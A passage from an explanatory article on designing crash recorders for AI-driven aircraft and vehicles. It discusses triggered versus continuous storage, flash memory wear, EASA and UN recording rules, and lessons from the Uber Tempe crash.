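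Event-triggered storage keeps the best data about the events that trigger it, but the trigger may depend on the software under investigation. If the detector misses another aircraft passing 50 metres away, the software won't save any data. Independent triggers would help, such as a sudden acceleration, a report from another aircraft or a button on the ground station. The recorder also needs a buffer that holds data from before the trigger.

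Storing only detections would have preserved the changing labels in the Uber case. But if the software had never detected Herzberg, the log would have contained no trace of her, and investigators could not have told whether the sensors or the software had failed.

A combination would be better than any one method. The recorder could keep detections and compressed video for 25 hours, and exact inputs for the last two minutes. This would take about 126 gigabytes for each camera. The exact inputs would survive a crash without any trigger, because nothing would overwrite them after the power failed. After a near miss, the recorder would still need a trigger to save them, or it would overwrite them within two minutes.

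The two-minute loop holds 22 gigabytes of data, but it would need more memory than that because flash memory wears out. If the chips tolerate 3,000 rewrites and the aircraft rewrites them in full every two minutes, they will last only 100 hours. Spreading the same data over a terabyte would extend their life to about 4,500 hours and keep the last hour and a half of data. The memory would also need protection from impact and fire, which ordinary drone memory cards lack.

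### Rules and proposals in 2026

EASA's recording guidance is the most relevant to aircraft, although it isn't binding. In the second issue of its concept paper on AI (March 2024), EASA asks for recording that starts automatically and continues while the system operates. The data should let investigators reconstruct the order of the system's inputs and outputs, find any breakdown in its communication with people, and identify unexpected behaviour. For airborne systems, EASA wants crash-protected memory, ways to find it, tools to retrieve the data if the memory is damaged, and the tools and documents to decode it.

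EASA separates accident investigation from two other uses of recorded data, an operator's routine monitoring and the manufacturer's checks on how the system performs in service. Those two uses don't need a crash-protected recorder, but a single recording system may serve all three. The guidance doesn't specify whether "inputs" means raw images or the detections that one part of the software passes to another. Investigators could rerun the detector only if the system recorded the raw images or the reduced ones the network received.

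That issue covers AI that assists people or works with them under human oversight. A proposed third issue, which was open for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to systems with limited or no human intervention (EASA, 2026). EASA published a separate proposal for detailed specifications in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that this proposal covers only the lower levels of AI, and that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

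SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It covers development and assurance rather than recorders, but investigators can judge a model's behaviour more easily if the manufacturer has documented what the model should do and how engineers tested it. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. By late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A related document on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

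The broadest proposal came from robotics. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) argued that every robot and autonomous system should continuously record its sensor data and relevant internal states. In the later RoboTIPS project, they and their colleagues built test versions for two small robots and drafted an open standard, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). Webb, Jirotka and colleagues envisaged investigators using the data as part of a wider investigation, which is sensible because much of what mattered in the Uber case was not in the logs. The ethical black box is still a voluntary proposal, and it doesn't specify how an aircraft should store terabytes of images or protect them in a crash.

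Rules for cars have gone further. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which require cars to store safety-related data. Officials expected them to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States voted for a parallel version under a separate agreement, but that vote doesn't by itself change American law. The law firm Sidley, analyzing the draft in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), considered it almost certain that the United States would not copy the text into its own regulations.

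The required recorder logs whether the automated system was driving, when it asked a person to take over, and when it detected a collision or a serious fault. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), which advised the British government, explains that certain events also trigger a more detailed recording. Conventional car recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the air bags, so they may miss a collision with a pedestrian. The air bags did not deploy in the Uber crash, but some of the Volvo's control modules saved 8 to 15 seconds of data.

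A correction to the draft in April 2026 made camera images mandatory from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules. The drafters amended the recording requirements again before the vote. Seven seconds would have covered the whole period in which Uber's software tracked Herzberg, but it would be too short for many aircraft accidents. In the Washington collision, the controller first told the helicopter crew about the jet almost two minutes before impact, and the jet's crew got their traffic alert 19 seconds before impact.

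Car recorders are also used to establish legal liability, which aviation investigators avoid doing. Chen and Hynd noted that in Great Britain, a record showing that the automated system was driving would make the company behind it liable instead of the person in the car. That gives the company an interest in what the recorder stores, so the draft UN rules sensibly required protection against tampering, standard data formats, and manufacturer instructions for interpreting the data.

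### Cost, trade secrets and false reassurance

CLEPA, the European car suppliers' trade association, welcomed the UN regulation but warned in *Shaping the standard* (2026) that storing non-essential data could raise cloud storage costs and complicate vehicle designs. This is a good argument against sending every image to a server, but a weaker one against keeping a short recording on board, which needs no cloud storage and only a modest amount of memory.

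A crash-protected recorder is harder to justify on small drones, because it could weigh more than the drone's cargo. A two-kilogram drone over farmland doesn't need the same recorder as an air taxi over a city. EASA wants the evidence it demands of manufacturers to be proportionate to the risk. For the smallest aircraft, an ordinary memory card and a brief log sent by radio may be enough.

Manufacturers may also object that raw inputs and model values would reveal trade secrets to competitors, but investigators don't need to publish them. A manufacturer could deposit each model with an independent laboratory, which would open it only after an accident, replay the recorded inputs and report the results. The laboratory would need secure computers and staff who don't work for a rival. Investigators would still have to disclose part of a secret that caused the accident, as the NTSB did when it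 published how Uber's software discarded tracking history.

The objection about false reassurance is harder to answer. Winfield and Jirotka argued that robots are unlikely to win public trust without the transparency of a recorder. But people may trust an aircraft because it has a recorder, even though the recorder doesn't make the software safer on its first flight. Collecting data also doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the danger in it. Before the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its engineers regularly reviewed video from the cameras.

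Regulators could require manufacturers to search routine recordings for particular weaknesses as a condition of approval. For example, software could list every object whose label changed more than three times in five seconds. Herzberg would have been on that list, and earlier pedestrians whom Uber's cars passed without hitting might have been too.
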